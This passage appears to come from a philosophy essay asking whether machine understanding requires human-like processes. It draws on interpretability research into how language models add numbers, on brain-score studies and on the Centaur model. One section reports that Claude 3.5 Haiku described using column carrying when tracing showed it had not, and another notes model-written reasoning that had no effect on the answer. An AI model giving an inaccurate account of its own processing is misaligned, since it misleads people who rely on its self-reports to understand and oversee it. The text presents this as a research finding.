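David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which scientists can describe anything that processes information. At the *computational* level, they describe what the system works out, for example that it puts numbers in order. Despite its name, this level leaves out how the system computes anything. At the *algorithmic* level, they describe the steps the system takes and the form in which it stores the numbers. At the *implementation* level, they describe the physical parts that carry out those steps. As Varma (2014) notes in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, the cognitive scientists Allen Newell, Zenon Pylyshyn and John Anderson proposed similar schemes.

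Pylyshyn also distinguished weak from strong equivalence. Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are *strongly equivalent* if they also compute those outputs by the same algorithm and from the same basic operations, which he called the functional architecture.

In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Buller says that for two procedures to be the same algorithm, every intermediate state in one must correspond to exactly one state in the other, and the states must occur in the same order. He discusses a computer that might be following either of two rules. One rule ends by adding *n*, and the other by adding 2*n* and then subtracting *n*. The answers are always identical, but the procedures are not strongly equivalent, because the second takes an unnecessary extra step.

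Pylyshyn needed the distinction to judge theories of human thought, and it does not settle whether a program understands anything.

### Two ways to sort eight cards

Suppose someone has to put eight numbered cards in order. With *insertion sort*, she builds up a sorted row. She takes each new card and compares it with the cards in the row, starting from the right, until she finds its place. The second card needs at most one comparison, the third at most two, and the eighth at most seven:

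$$1+2+3+4+5+6+7=28.$$

With *merge sort*, she first sorts the cards into four pairs. She then merges the pairs into two rows of four, and those into one row of eight. To merge two rows, she compares their front cards, takes the lower one and repeats. Each comparison places one card and the last card needs none, so merging rows that contain $m$ cards in total takes at most $m-1$ comparisons. The total is at most

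$$4\times 1+2\times 3+1\times 7=17.$$

The two methods are weakly equivalent, since they always produce the same sorted row. But an observer could tell them apart by timing them, without looking inside. Suppose each comparison takes one second. If the cards are already in order, insertion sort takes 7 seconds, and if they are in reverse order, it takes 28. Merge sort takes 12 seconds in both cases.

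Researchers rank problems by how many steps a proposed algorithm needs and by how long people take, then compare the rankings. Pylyshyn called this *relative complexity evidence*. How long different problems take can also reveal the form in which a system stores information. In *Mind Body World*, Dawson (2013) gives the example of a table of distances between cities in Alberta. Anyone who has the table can immediately read off that Edmonton is 439 kilometres from Fort McMurray, but needs much more work to find the direction. With a map, the direction is easy to find and the distance takes longer.

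Buller describes a 1966 memory experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg. People saw a list of one to six digits and then said whether a particular digit had been on it. They took longer with longer lists, but the digit's position made no difference, which suggests that they went through the whole list even after finding the digit. A machine that stopped as soon as it found the digit would give the same answers by a different, more efficient process, and it would be odd to say that it understood the question less well.

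However, the time a process takes depends on the hardware as well as the algorithm. Buller points out that researchers can predict a pattern of times from a count of steps only if steps of the same kind always take about the same time. He argues that they can assume this about people only if each kind of computational step corresponds to a particular kind of brain process. If he is right, they cannot discover which algorithm people use without considering the brain.

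That limits the evidence, but it doesn't tie an algorithm to one kind of hardware. A person with cards can use either sorting method, and so can a silicon chip. Engineers have built general-purpose computing machines from gears, LEGO and hydraulic valves, as Dawson mentions. Philosophers call this *multiple realisability*: different physical systems can carry out the same process.

### A dilemma for the process-similarity view

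If defenders of the process-similarity view describe processes coarsely, at Marr's computational level, everything that sorts correctly has the same process, so requiring a match adds little to requiring the same behaviour. If they describe processes finely enough to include nerve cells and their chemistry, anything without a human brain fails before anyone has examined it. Nobody knows which details of the brain matter, which is why Harnad called a requirement to match all of them arbitrary.

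Multiple realisability makes the finer standard harder to defend. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) discusses the idea in connection with language models and observes that planes and birds both propel themselves through the air. It also warns that predicting human behaviour does not make a network a model of human cognition. This warning does not decide whether a machine understands, since a plane is a poor model of a bird but still flies. Flight shows that some abilities do not depend on one mechanism, but it cannot show that understanding is one of them.

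Block tries to close this gap with his Martians, since he thinks it would be chauvinistic to count their unfamiliar mechanism against them. The primatologist Frans de Waal called a similar mistake "anthropodenial," and *Agentic Large Language Models* warns against it in judging AI.

Like the charge of anthropocentric bias, the charge of chauvinism fails if there is a good reason for the requirement, which could exist for one mental property and not another. Palminteri and Wu cite Block (2025) as an example of the view that we should not attribute consciousness to a system without some physical similarity to us. Someone could hold that view and still think the Martians are intelligent.

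The algorithmic level lies between the two extremes and is the best choice for a defender of the process-similarity view. A silicon machine can run the same algorithm as a person, but perfect answers don't guarantee that it does. A defender who chooses this level must also assume that there is a human algorithm to match.

### People who do the same task differently

Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, asked 3,450 people to find the hidden order of six images. Participants chose two images at a time to compare, and the images swapped places if they were in the wrong order. The researchers identified eight classes of algorithm from the sequences of choices. The two most common were selection sort, which always makes the same 15 comparisons, and gnome sort, which uses earlier results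 to decide what to compare next and sometimes needs only five.

Most participants could learn from earlier ones, but 150 had to work alone. Of these, 26 used selection sort, 20 used gnome sort, and 84 used no method that the researchers could identify. Yang, Thompson and Kidd (2025), in *Children spontaneously discover efficient solutions to a difficult sorting task*, found even less uniformity when they asked 123 children to sort six cartoon rabbits hidden behind a wall. The children's choices fitted a known algorithm in only 230 of 667 trials. Some children used a recognisable method but still got the order wrong, so in people too, a recognisable process doesn't guarantee a correct result.

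A machine that used selection sort would match some of these people and not others, yet nobody would say that the people who used gnome sort didn't understand the task. The defender could reply that a machine may use any method that some human uses. But if one participant had been the first person ever to use gnome sort, this rule would have denied that she understood the task, because her process matched nobody else's, even though she had found a better way to do it.

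The defender could widen the rule again to cover any method that a human *could* use, but this would exclude almost nothing. With enough time, a person can follow the instructions for any algorithm, including the arithmetic inside a language model, just as Searle follows instructions in the Chinese room.

A better reply is that people may sort in different ways but build all their methods from the same basic mental operations, their functional architecture. A machine with different basic operations would then fail the test however it sorted. But someone who has no idea how to sort presumably has the same basic operations as someone who sorts well, so these operations cannot explain why one person understands sorting and another does not. At most they are a background condition for understanding, and the defender would have to explain why no other set of operations would do.

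Differences among people also make it harder to judge whether a model's processes match ours. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that researchers usually compare models with average human performance, which may hide important variation. For example, if one person needs 15 comparisons to complete a task and another needs 5, a model that always needs 10 matches their average but resembles neither.

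### Seven features of problem-solving

In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) propose a level of description coarser than an algorithm but finer than a list of outputs. They argue that intelligence consists in attempting, failing and revising, and they describe this activity by seven features. Two systems that share these features count as equivalent even if they realise them in quite different ways.

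This gives three grades of equivalence. The lowest is weak equivalence, as Pylyshyn defined it. The highest is his strong equivalence, which Richardson and colleagues rename *hard* equivalence. They use "strong" for their own middle grade, a match on the seven features.

They reject Pylyshyn's standard for AI as neither attainable nor desirable. A transformer trained on text is unlikely to run the same algorithm as a brain, and they think having different kinds of intelligence is valuable partly because they work differently. They consider weak equivalence too easy to meet because it reveals nothing about process. They rate Centaur, a model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, as at most weakly equivalent to people.

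These are good reasons for engineers not to aim at hard equivalence, but they do not show that it is the wrong standard for crediting a machine with understanding. A standard may be correct even if no machine ever meets it, and a different process may be valuable without amounting to understanding.

The table lists the seven features and the ratings for nine kinds of AI system, most of them agents that plan and act over many steps. Richardson and colleagues based the ratings on published research and ran no experiments of their own.

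| Feature | What a solver does | Do current AI systems do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and revision | Makes attempts and revises them when they fail | Yes, but some do so only on hard tasks |
| Extension over time | Returns to a problem and reworks earlier efforts | In appearance only |
| Engagement with uncertainty | Notices a badly posed question and holds off from answering | In appearance only |
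| Feedback with the medium | Changes course when a proof, canvas or program resists | Yes, if they use tools |
| Value-laden framing | Judges which problems are worth solving | No, though systems that automate research appear to |
| Accountability to others | Responds to challenges in dialogue | Some appear to |
| Formation | Approaches new problems differently because of past practice | Some appear to |

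The features clearly avoid the fine-grained side of the dilemma. Richardson and colleagues find the same cycle of trial and revision in honeybee swarms choosing a nest site, and in a slime mould, a single cell with no nervous system, that builds efficient networks. A slime mould can begin to meet this standard, so the standard does not require a human brain. For the same reason, it no longer belongs to the process-similarity view and is instead a version of the process-constraint view.

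It is harder to say whether the features add anything to behaviour. Richardson and colleagues want to score people and machines in a "process audit" that covers everything a solver does during a task. An examiner might pose a question with no single answer, introduce new information halfway through, or dispute the solver's conclusion. These tests are harder than an ordinary exam, but they still test behaviour. Block's lookup machine could pass all three if its programmers had listed conversations with false starts, doubts and sensible replies to objections.

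An examiner would catch the lookup machine with one further test, which is to bring the solver back later, delete any stored record of the earlier session, and check whether it has learned anything. The lookup machine would have to start again, because it depends entirely on the record of the conversation. An ordinary language model would fail too, because its parameters stay fixed between conversations. But so would a person with severe amnesia, who may understand a joke perfectly well while she is hearing it.

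Richardson and colleagues go beyond behaviour when they distinguish carrying out a feature from merely displaying it. A model may write out a chain of reasoning that had no effect on its answer. When a task is too hard for the model to solve without intermediate steps, the written reasoning helps produce the answer. This distinction concerns what caused the answer, so behaviour alone may not reveal it.

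However, they do not apply the distinction consistently. In their view, an AI agent that reads back its own notes only appears to carry earlier work forward, because the solver itself must carry it. Yet they say the slime mould has a memory when it avoids places where it senses its own slime, even though this memory lies outside its body. They would need to explain why a slime trail belongs to the solver but a file of notes does not.

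Even a consistent version would fit intelligence, which is their subject, better than understanding. Someone who gets a pun at once makes no failed attempts, and a slime mould revises its routes without understanding why one is shorter.

Much of their argument that intelligence consists in this activity rests on how people learn. They cite a field experiment in which school students with unrestricted access to an AI tool solved more mathematics problems, but scored 17% lower than other students once they lost access. The result is good evidence that people need to struggle with problems to acquire a skill, but it does not show that the struggle is part of the skill, or that a system could not acquire the skill another way.

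### From sufficient similarity to necessary similarity

The process-similarity view gets much of its appeal from an argument by analogy. If a machine explains puns by the same processes as people who understand them, it probably understands them too. This makes similarity one reason to credit a machine with understanding, but it doesn't show that a machine with different processes lacks understanding.

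A calculation shows what the argument leaves out. Let $U$ stand for the claim that a machine understands puns, and $S$ for the claim that its process is like ours. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it understands despite having a different process is

$$P(U\mid \neg S)=\frac{P(\neg S\mid U)\,P(U)}{P(\neg S)}.$$

Suppose an observer starts with a 50% estimate that a machine understands. She expects to find a human-like process in 60% of machines that understand and 10% of those that don't. If she finds a human-like process, her estimate rises to 86%. If she finds a different one, it falls to 31%, so the difference is evidence against understanding but doesn't rule it out.

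Her estimate falls to zero only if $P(\neg S\mid U)=0$, that is, if nothing understands except by a human-like process. The strict view depends on this further premise, which the analogy does not establish. Everyone known to understand puns has had a human brain, but also a liver. If the lack of other examples were enough to show that the brain's processes are necessary, it would also show that the liver is. A defender of the strict view has to explain why only the brain's processes matter.

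Palminteri and Wu draw a similar line about consciousness. They think people are probably justified in attributing consciousness to Neanderthals without having observed their behaviour, because Neanderthals were so like us in body and genes. They treat similarity as sufficient here but deny that it is necessary, pointing out that processes such as learning occur in species with very different brains, and even in single cells. A defender of the strict view could fairly answer that understanding is less widespread than learning, but that is a claim about understanding in particular, and she would need evidence for it.

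Millière and Rathkopf describe how research could proceed without that premise. Researchers start from human abilities, but as they discover how a model works, they revise their account of those abilities and may end up with categories that fit machines better than people. A defender of the strict view would object that the researchers are then no longer asking about understanding. She can make this objection only if she already has an account of what understanding is.

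One account identifies understanding with a particular brain process. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) describes philosophers who hold that at least some mental states are types of brain state, much as water is H₂O. If understanding were such a process, a machine without it would lack understanding however well it performed. But these philosophers often focus on states such as pain and the taste of pineapple, where how the state feels seems essential. Someone who thinks understanding is a grasp of connections has less reason to identify it with a brain process.

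The comparison with water also shows how much work remains. Chemists could examine samples from rivers, rain and ice and use water's composition to explain why it boils and freezes as it does. Anyone making a similar case about understanding would have to explain how a particular human process lets people connect the two senses of a pun, and why a process that connected them differently would leave something out.

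## How processes found inside language models compare with human ones

Addition is an easier place than wordplay to look for a process that people and models might share. Schools teach specific methods for it, and researchers can give a model thousands of sums, record its activations and test how much its answers depend on those activations. Most of their results come from models that newer ones have replaced.

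### Rough size and last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network with 30 million features to imitate the model's MLPs, then used it to map how features influence one another. Because this map describes an imitation of Claude, they tested such maps by altering features in Claude itself and observing its output.

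The model worked along two paths at once. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, which dealt only with last digits, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Only one number close to 92 ends in 5, so the two paths together give 95.

Someone who learned column addition at school would add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down 5, carrying the one, and then adding 3, 5 and 1. Lindsey and colleagues found no carrying in the paths they traced in the model. They do note that many people, like the model, have memorised the sums of single digits.

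People also have more than one way to add. In 1999 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues taught Russian–English bilinguals new sums in one of their languages. The participants later solved exact sums more slowly in the other language, but the language made no difference to approximate sums. This suggests that people, like Claude, estimate and calculate in partly separate ways. But a person who estimates that 36 + 59 is a little under 100 can use the estimate as a check, because column addition alone gives her 95. Claude's last-digit path cannot supply the 9 in 95, so the model needs its estimate to produce the answer.

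People find it harder to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that distances between a language model's representations of numbers follow a similar pattern, but they warn that such results can depend on which layer researchers examine and how they measure distance.

Mistakes would not necessarily reveal which method a system used. A person who forgets to carry gets 85, and a model would give the same answer if its last digit was right but its estimate came out near 85.

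### What the model says it did

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced this longer conversation, they found the same features active as before, so Claude's explanation was wrong. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add as training adjusted its parameters to produce right answers.

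Claude stated a correct procedure that it had not used. This is a problem for Leyton-Brown and Shoham's shortcut of accepting a clearly stated procedure in place of many further answers, because the shortcut assumes that the system used the procedure it stated.

But the mismatch does not show that Claude fails to understand addition. An adult who knows at a glance that the answer is 95 might also say she carried the one, because she learned to explain sums that way.

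The last-digit feature was also active in tasks other than sums, such as when the model had to supply the publication year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. Few people would work out a citation this way, so the example hardly shows a resemblance to human processes. It still matters to defenders of the process-constraint view, because the same component does the same job in very different settings, whereas each entry in Blockhead's table serves only one input.

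Lindsey and colleagues say their method satisfactorily explains only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures a small part of what happens inside the model. The model may therefore also use mechanisms they did not see to compute 36 + 59.

### Adding by turning a dial

The tiny network that Beckmann and Queloz discuss learned to do addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. It stores each number as a point on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles, a method that no school teaches. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Clock algorithm.

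Suppose that the sums wrap around at $p$, so that $p=12$ for an ordinary clock. With $w=2\pi/p$, the network represents the number $a$ by the pair $(\cos wa,\ \sin wa)$. It can then combine two numbers with the identities

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb,$$

$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb.$$

On a clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The point for 9 is $(0,\,-1)$ and the point for 5 is about $(-0.87,\ 0.5)$. The first identity gives $0\times(-0.87)-(-1)\times 0.5=0.5$. The second gives $(-1)\times(-0.87)+0\times 0.5=0.87$. The point $(0.5,\ 0.87)$ is at 60°, which is 2 on the clock.

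To choose its answer, the network gives each candidate $c$ the score

$$\cos w(a+b-c).$$

For 9 + 5, the candidate answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 each get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

Most people would instead count up from 9, or add to get 14 and then subtract 12. People and the network reach the same answers by different steps, so they differ at the algorithmic level. A child who turns the hands of a toy clock does something closer to what the network does, but without multiplying cosines.

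Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the same method in three general language models. Tested on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. All three stored numbers in a shape like a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The line carries information about a number's size, and the circle that repeats every 10 carries its last digit.

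They then tested whether the models used this shape. Erasing the helix from GPT-J's representation of a number reduced the model's performance about as much as erasing the whole representation. They also found that some attention heads copy the two numbers to the end of the prompt, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn this helix into an answer.

The researchers could not isolate the step in which the model combines the two numbers, and only suppose that it uses identities like those above. Their evidence about how models store numbers is therefore stronger than their evidence about how models add them. They also point out that decimal digits repeat every ten, every hundred and so on, so the helix and a written number hold similar information. But two systems that store similar information may not use it in the same way.

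### Similar networks with different algorithms

Zhong and colleagues trained small networks to do sums that wrap around at 59. Some used the Clock algorithm. Others, which differed mainly in how much they could use attention, learned a method the researchers call the Pizza algorithm.

This method also starts with points on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between them. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies halfway from the centre to the 7. The midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 2, such as 1 and 1, or 10 and 4, lie on the same straight line through the centre. The network only has to recognise which line a midpoint is near. Its score for a candidate is

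$$\left|\cos \frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\,\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor at the front is 0.5 for 9 + 5, so the right answer still scores highest, but by a smaller margin. For 9 + 3 the factor is zero, because the two numbers are directly opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the clock, so every candidate scores the same. Networks that use this method avoid this problem by running several versions at once, with the numbers in a different order around each circle.

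That weakness helped the researchers tell the algorithms apart. When they isolated a single circle in one network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the output scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. Slight changes to a network's width or attention strength could determine which algorithm it learned. Some networks seemed to mix the two, and many used methods without circles.

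A later reply, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), argues that both kinds of network follow the same abstract algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders after division by several others.

In finer detail, these networks differ from one another as well as from people. That alone is no reason to credit one kind with understanding and not the other, just as it isn't for people who sort by different methods. The opposite-points problem is a better reason to prefer one method, because it affects which answers a network is likely to get wrong.

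Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme example in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They compared pairs of networks that draw the same picture, one produced by an open-ended process of evolution and the other by standard training. In the evolved networks, single parts tended to control meaningful features of the picture, such as whether a skull's mouth was open. In the trained networks, the same information was scattered and tangled together, which the researchers call a fractured entangled representation.

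The study did not compare either network with a person, so it does not show whether their processes resemble human ones. But in this case, perfect output clearly reveals nothing about internal organisation. The result also gives proponents of the process-constraint view something to test, since altering a well-organised network should produce sensible variations on the picture, while altering a fractured one should mostly spoil it. The networks are tiny and each draws one image, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to a large language model.

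### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe a less elegant method of addition. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, two of which Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied. They concluded that these models combine many narrow rules, or a "bag of heuristics", rather than following a single algorithm or memorising every sum.

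One neuron in Llama3-8B becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range slightly more likely to be the model's output. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as a number being even. When the model computes 226 − 68, no single neuron determines the answer, but many of them each make 158 slightly more likely, and together they make it the most likely output.

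About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. An automatic procedure classified 91% of these neurons as following a recognisable rule. Disabling all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on problems where the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and reduced it less on other problems. The neurons for a rule therefore help to cause the right answers, mainly on problems where that rule applies.

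The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that takes input from the period-ten circle in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix would respond whenever an answer ends in a particular digit, and Nikankin and colleagues could count that as a narrow rule. They also say that Fourier features, the circles in the helix, are only part of the mechanism.

People use narrow rules too. Someone adding 36 and 59 might notice that 59 is one less than 60 and work out 36 + 60 − 1. People normally settle on one such trick and follow it through, whereas the model combines many weak hints at the same time. This difference fits Beckmann and Queloz's picture of many mechanisms that work in parallel with no central control.

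Some of the difference may come from how the models receive numbers. All four receive 226 as a single token, while a person sees three digits and can line them up in columns. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models which receive one digit at a time might add differently. Column addition requires separate digits, so there is little reason to fault a model that never receives them for not using it.

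### Do models carry?

Small models trained only on arithmetic can learn a method closer to the one taught in school. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small network trained on multiplication builds an explicit record of the carry, provided there is a space before each digit of the answer. According to the paper, large language models may lack such a record because their training text never required them to carry systematically.

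*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) divides five-digit addition into steps, such as adding a pair of digits and using a carry from the previous column, and finds signs of these steps in a small network. This is some evidence that the network's process resembles ours, but the researchers took the steps from human practice before they looked inside the network, so they were more likely to notice human steps than unfamiliar ones.

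In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a newer general model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to anticipate carries from columns it has not yet reached. The researchers think it does this by tracking a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential and which looks less like the 1 that a person writes at the top of a column.

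In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds column is

$$\frac{14}{10}+\frac{11}{100}=1.51,$$

and rounding down gives the correct carry of 1. If the model's estimate is slightly inaccurate, the carry still comes out as 1. But when the true value is 0.99 or 1.01, a small error is enough to change the carry, and the answer is then off by one in that column. The model's mistakes do bunch around these thresholds. Someone who works from right to left and carries whole numbers has no reason to find such sums especially hard. The model and the person both keep track of carries, then, but they represent them differently, and the difference shows up in their errors.

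Wen and colleagues could often read the right digit from the model's activations even when the model wrote the wrong one. They corrected many of its mistakes by checking two of these internal signals against each other. A wrong output therefore does not always mean that the model failed to work out the answer.

### Reasoning models and written working

Many recent models write out their working before they answer, so a model can use the school method in writing, whatever method it uses internally. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied this in Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published versions from successive stages of training. In the last stage, the model earns rewards for answers that a program can check.

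Dalton first looked for carries in the activations. Probes could detect them well, but changing them rarely had the right effect. In one experiment, he took 64 pairs of sums that differed in whether a certain column received a carry, and used a method that learns which part of an activation to swap between them. If the model used that part as its record of the carry, the swap should have changed only one digit of the answer. This happened in 12.5% of cases in the final version of the model and 1.6% in the earliest. A cruder method, which copied whole activations at a chosen layer, never worked. Dalton notes that he may have looked in the wrong places or assumed too simple a form for the carry. His experiments therefore give no firm evidence on whether the model carries internally as people do.

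The written working had clearer effects. Writing it out raised the final version's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, counting only the problems it finished both with and without working. The earlier versions did not improve significantly. When Dalton gave one version's working to another, all versions did better with the final version's working. He also blocked the model from attending to particular passages. In the final version, blocking statements about carries changed what it wrote next more than blocking randomly chosen passages did.

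In this case, Olmo's account of its method describes something that helps to produce the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for an explanation only after it had answered, so its explanation could not have contributed. A person who adds on paper also relies on what she has written, and Olmo's written working resembles hers in that respect. The processing between written steps may still be quite unlike anything a person does.

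The length of a model's written reasoning is roughly comparable to the time a person takes over a problem. If a model writes more on problems that take people longer, this might suggest a similar process. Shah and colleagues advise caution, because length can also reflect habits of style or the format the user asked for, and the answer may already be detectable in the activations before the reasoning begins.

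Reasoning models often write "Wait" and reconsider, much like a person who has noticed a mistake. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces what leads to this word by comparing a reasoning model with the model it was trained from. The extra training changed the computation surprisingly little, and seems to have put existing representations to a new use. Earlier signs of backtracking in the text made another "Wait" more likely, which fits the way induction circuits continue patterns. The model also wrote "Wait" when a typo in the prompt seemed to have confused it. The model may still be checking for mistakes, but the word "Wait" is poor evidence that it is.

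*AI-rithmetic* (2026) finds that when frontier reasoning models get long sums wrong, they have mainly misaligned digits or mishandled carries. People who add long columns by hand make both mistakes. But the accuracy of GPT models rises and falls regularly as the numbers get longer, because of how tokens group the digits. A person reading single digits would not show that pattern, so the same kind of mistake has a different cause in models and in people.

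### Intermediate steps and plans

Outside arithmetic, Lindsey and colleagues found processes in Claude 3.5 Haiku that look more human. They asked it to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identified the state before its capital, as a person might. The model also used a more direct association between Dallas and Austin.

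Researchers found something like planning when a language model wrote rhymed verse. Before the model began the second line of a couplet, features for possible rhyming words such as "rabbit" were already active, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. In tests on 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for a different word, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. Human poets also often choose a rhyme first and write towards it. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may sometimes improvise.

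These processes are alike in the order of their steps, a fairly coarse level of description. A person and a model can both identify Texas before answering "Austin" while storing and retrieving the fact in quite different ways. This difference hardly matters for the process-constraint view, because identifying Texas first lets the model still answer correctly when someone changes the state.

### Predicting brain activity

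Researchers also compare models with people by recording people's brain activity while they listen to a story, then running the same story through a language model. They use part of the data to fit a formula that predicts the activity at each recording site from the model's activations, and test it on the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the model's *brain score*. These scores have risen steadily over the past few years.

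No model can predict everything, because recordings contain noise. The highest score that a perfect model could reach is the *noise ceiling*. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give a standard formula for the case in which researchers average $n$ recordings of the same story:

$$\text{ceiling}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_\eta^2/n}},$$

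where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the brain's repeatable response and $\sigma_\eta^2$ is the variance of the noise. If the noise has four times the variance of the response, the ceiling is 0.45 for a single recording and 0.89 for an average of sixteen. A model that scores 0.36 on a single recording has therefore reached about 80% of what is possible.

Researchers have to estimate the ceiling, and Maier and colleagues show that common methods set it too low in various settings. If someone estimated the ceiling in this example at 0.36, the model would look perfect. Maier and colleagues also cite a 2025 critique by van Bree and colleagues of a related mistake. The correlation between two halves of the data limits the share of variance that a model can explain, which is the square of the model's correlation with the data. Researchers who treat this limit as a limit on the model's correlation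 will overrate the model. If the two halves correlate at 0.49, for instance, the model's correlation can be as high as 0.7.

Even if a model's activations predict a listener's brain recordings nearly as well as possible, the model and the brain may process language differently. Both respond to the same words, so features of those words, such as when each one starts or how common it is, can help predict one from the other. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) tested for this in three sets of recordings by comparing real model activations with controls such as random numbers and activations shifted in time. The real activations beat a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but never beat both the baseline and the best control. The controls accounted for the apparent match in all 146 of the paper's final assessments.

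Jia checked that his test could be passed, because a test that everything fails would prove little. In one set of recordings, patterns of activity from one session matched those from another on all nine of his measures. But in another set, even one person's brain failed to match another's, so a model's failure on that set is little evidence of how different it is from people. His results give strong reason not to treat a prediction score as evidence that models and people share a process, but weaker reason to think they don't share one.

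*The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by training a language model to make its internal representations resemble brain recordings. Training on scrambled recordings or random numbers raised the similarity score from 0.095 to about 0.31, and real recordings added only another 0.028. The extra training also did not improve the model's grammar.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. It compares a model trained to become worse at predicting brain activity with one trained to keep that ability. The model that kept it did better in every area of linguistics tested. So what a model uses to predict brain activity does seem to overlap with what it needs for language. But the overlap could be information about grammar and meaning that any competent user of the language must have, regardless of how they process it. Losing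 that information would harm both abilities.

Brain scores therefore suggest some similarity in what models and people represent, but they provide very little evidence about whether the two process it by the same steps. A defender of the process-similarity view at the algorithmic level would need that evidence.

### Centaur

Richardson and colleagues report that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, on more than ten million choices from 160 experiments. Centaur predicts people's behaviour in new tasks better than models that psychologists designed for those tasks, so the behavioural evidence that it resembles a human mind is stronger than for almost any other system.

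The match extends to some human weaknesses. In the two-step task, participants make a first choice that usually leads to a particular second choice, which may bring a reward. Some people work out which first choice is most likely to lead to the reward, others repeat whatever worked last time, and many do a bit of both. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) recounts that Centaur produced a similar mixture of planners and repeaters when it performed the task itself, but objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning.

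*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the related complaint that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition. It argues that the same approach would work for almost any data with statistical regularities, including data that no human produced. This is a good reason to doubt that Centaur explains how people think, but neither objection shows that it works differently from people. Othello-GPT developed a record of the board during training, although nobody designed it to. To find out whether Centaur plans, researchers would have to examine its internal processes.

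Tests in which Centaur's predictions stopped matching people's behaviour are better evidence. Richardson and colleagues describe one in which researchers slightly changed the wording of a task, which changed its meaning for people. People then behaved differently, but Centaur's predictions stayed the same. In another test, researchers removed the instructions or replaced them with misleading ones, and Centaur often still predicted people's original choices accurately. A person who had never read the instructions would not know what to do. Centaur can presumably predict choices without them because a participant's earlier choices are a good guide to her later ones.

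Researchers found this difference in process without examining the model's internals, and better predictions on the original experiments could not have revealed it. The difference matters even to people who don't care whether models resemble humans, because a model that ignores what its instructions mean understands the task poorly.

Researchers have compared systems with people on how they go about a task as well as on what they choose. Centaur's approach was closer to people's than that of agents built from the most capable current models, but it could still be distinguished from a person's. Training a model directly on measures of process made it more like people on the tasks it had practised but hardly more so on new ones, so it seems to have learned what the human process looks like in particular tasks rather than the process itself.

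## Whether a model's words are connected to the world

Harnad accepts that different algorithms can do the same job, so he need not object to a model that adds numbers in an unfamiliar way. He objects that a language model's words lack grounding, which is a connection, through sensing and acting, to the things they refer to. A robot with synthetic nerves could have such a connection, so the demand for grounding fits the process-constraint view better than the process-similarity view.

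### Learning a language from its dictionary

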